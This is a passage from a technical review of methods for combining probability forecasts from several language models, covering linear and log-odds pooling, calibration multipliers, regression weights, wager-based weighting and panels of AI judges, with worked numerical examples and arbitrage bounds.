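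Peng and colleagues' results by topic show the same pattern. On finance questions, where the best pairs' coefficients totaled between 0.54 and 0.82, 82% of pairs matched or beat the target under the linear rule. On politics questions, where the totals were between 0.81 and 1.00, only 22% of pairs matched or beat it. In one finance group, the best pair's coefficients were 0.538 and 0, so the pooled forecast was just Claude 3.5 Sonnet's probability multiplied by 0.538. It had a Brier score of 0.201, compared with 0.247 for the target, Claude 3 Opus.

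This also makes the comparison with log-odds pooling less informative. The learned log-odds rule has no constant term, so when both models give 0.5 it must return 0.5. It can move forecasts towards or away from 0.5 but, unlike the linear rule, it can't lower all of them. With equal weights, neither rule makes that correction, and the two performed about equally well. So the study doesn't show that averaging probabilities is better than averaging log-odds.

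Combining the models probably helps beyond correcting them individually. Peng and colleagues corrected each weaker model separately, using a formula that can lower all of its forecasts. The best corrected model matched or beat the target in seven of the 16 groups, but it matched or beat the best pair in only two. The pairs had an advantage because each group contained more pairs than single models to choose from. A better test of combining would correct each model first and then fit weights that sum to 1, which would also produce a linear pool of the corrected forecasts.

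### Calibration after averaging

The AIA Forecaster departs from linear pooling in its last step, which multiplies the log-odds of the combined forecast by √3 (about 1.73) and so pushes the forecast away from one half. Alur and colleagues add this step because, they argue, language models hedge too much. Applied to the average of ten runs, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. On the same questions, the median forecast of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.1110, which is not statistically distinguishable from the system's score.

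If all ten runs give 0.8, the calibrated forecast is 0.917, a departure of about 0.23. The calibration step treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically, so it can't cause a sure loss on a single yes-or-no question, but it can when there are three or more exclusive answers. In the election example, it changes the averages of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 to 0.414, 0.414 and 0.022. These total 0.85, so an opponent who buys all three tickets gains 0.15.

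The best correction depends on the questions. When Alur and colleagues estimated the multiplier from a different benchmark instead of fixing it at √3, the score was 0.1104, and a little under half of the improvement disappeared. Peng and colleagues' linear rule usually lowered a forecast of 0.8, while Alur and colleagues' correction raises it, even though both studies used ForecastBench questions. An operator should therefore test either correction on their own models and questions before adopting it.

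### Rules with negative coefficients

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models, without web search, on 94 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold. All the questions were resolved after the models' training data ended. The simple average of the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. The median scored 0.343. A logistic regression that Douven fitted to 160 older questions scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264.

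The logistic regression multiplies each model's probability by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. Nine of the 15 models have negative coefficients, so the pooled probability falls when one of them raises its probability for an event, which cannot happen in a linear pool.

Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. One that he found applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's. It had a Brier score of 0.243 on the 94 questions, although the search had used about half of them. It returns 0.5 whenever the two models agree, even if both give 0.9, and its forecasts always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Much of its advantage over the average may therefore come from staying close to 0.5 on questions where the models were overconfident.

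Douven attributes the regression's better score to its use of differences between the models' errors. The size of a model's coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors, and almost none with its accuracy. With 15 models, the 0.48 correlation falls short of the roughly 0.52 needed for significance at the 5% level. The regression was closer to the truth than the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its better score came from large improvements on a minority of them.

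Fitting coefficients to old questions carries another risk, because the answers may be in a model's training data. Douven's original set had 208 questions, many of which were resolved before some models' training data ended. On that set, the average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the average of ten large ones. On the 94 later questions, the gap was only 8.9%. A rule fitted to the older questions could therefore weight models by what they memorized instead of how well they forecast.

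Access to current information can matter much more than the pooling rule. On 64 markets that were still open when Alur and colleagues made their forecasts, their system had a Brier score of 0.100 with web search and 0.361 without it.

### Weights set by wagers

Luo and colleagues let the models set their own weights through wagers, which can differ between questions. A model that wagers w receives w times the difference between its own score and a baseline that depends only on the other models, minus cw², where c is a constant. If its expected advantage over the baseline is a, its expected payoff is wa − cw², which is highest at w = a/(2c). A model with an expected advantage of 0.3 should therefore wager three times as much as one with an expected advantage of 0.1, and a model with a negative expected advantage should wager nothing.

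In tests on four sets of exam-style questions and one forecasting benchmark, this mechanism was about as accurate as methods that learn the weights centrally. One version has a property that Luo and colleagues call "no-arbitrage", which means that no model can guarantee itself a positive payment. This property doesn't prevent an opponent from locking in a profit against the pooled forecasts when an operator prices linked questions separately.

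High accuracy in these studies is not evidence of coherence. Douven, Aitchison and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all report accuracy, and Peng and colleagues also report calibration, but none of them report arbitrage profits. Yuan and colleagues measured both accuracy and arbitrage profits in their tests of repair, described earlier, and found that averaging improved accuracy but left much of the incoherence.

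### AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges to score answers or check another system's work. Alur and colleagues tested several judges that read ten forecasts of the same event and produced a final forecast.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No combination | 0.1199 |
| Judge picks the best forecast | 0.1191 |
| Judge reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
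| Judge searches for evidence to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first two judges were less accurate than the simple average. Alur and colleagues noticed that language models tend to give too much weight to outlying opinions. The judge that could search did better because it could bring in new evidence, and it replaced the average only when it was highly confident.

A panel of judges improves on a single judge by an amount that depends on how correlated their errors are. Alur and colleagues used a model as a judge to detect search results that revealed the outcome of a supposedly future event. They checked 502 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had caught 16 of 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 of 477 clean results. If three judges had these error rates and their errors were independent, a majority vote would catch about 70% of leaks instead of 64%, and would wrongly flag about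 5% of clean results instead of 14%. If all three made the same mistakes, the panel would be no better than one judge. Judges built on similar models, or given the same instructions, are likely to share many errors.

The near-unanimity condition limits how far a panel can contradict a ranking that all its judges share. Suppose each judge gives the probability that an answer is correct, and every judge rates answer A at least as high as answer B. A panel with a departure of ε can then rate A below B by at most ε, because the condition allows ε/2 times the spread, and the difference between a ticket on A and a ticket on B has a spread of 2. If the judges instead give probabilities for grades from 1 to 5, the difference between two grades runs from −4 to 4, a spread of 8, so the limit is 4ε grade points. A departure of 0.02 would allow a reversal of up to 0.08 points.

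If every judge puts A ahead by at least some margin, the largest possible reversal shrinks by that margin. Suppose judge 1 gives A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and judge 2 gives them 0.5 and 0.4. A then leads by 0.1 in every linear pool. But if the weight on judge 1 is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, as could happen when the judges' stated confidence sets the weights, the panel's scores are 0.58 for A and 0.72 for B. These scores differ from those of the nearest linear pool by a total of 0.24. Subtracting the judges' margin of 0.1 gives a maximum reversal of 0.14, which equals B's lead in the panel's scores.

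Many rules that aren't linear pools still never reverse a unanimous ranking of two answers. The median, Peng and colleagues' learned linear rule and the AIA Forecaster's calibration step never lower a score when the judges raise theirs. If every judge prefers answer A to answer B and the panel uses the same rule for both, A therefore can't fall below B. Rules with negative coefficients can reverse such a ranking. Suppose judge 1 gives A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and judge 2 gives them 0.9 and 0.5. Douven's two-model formula, with judge 2's score subtracted from judge 1's, gives A 0.5 and B 0.574, although both judges prefer A.

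A panel's scores can keep the answers in order and still put an answer on the wrong side of a fixed pass mark. Suppose two judges both give an answer 0.8. The learned linear rule, with coefficients of 0.595 and 0.075, scores it at 0.536, so it fails a pass mark of 0.6 even though both judges scored it above that. The AIA Forecaster's calibration step raises the score to 0.917, which would pass the answer at a mark of 0.9, higher than either judge's score.
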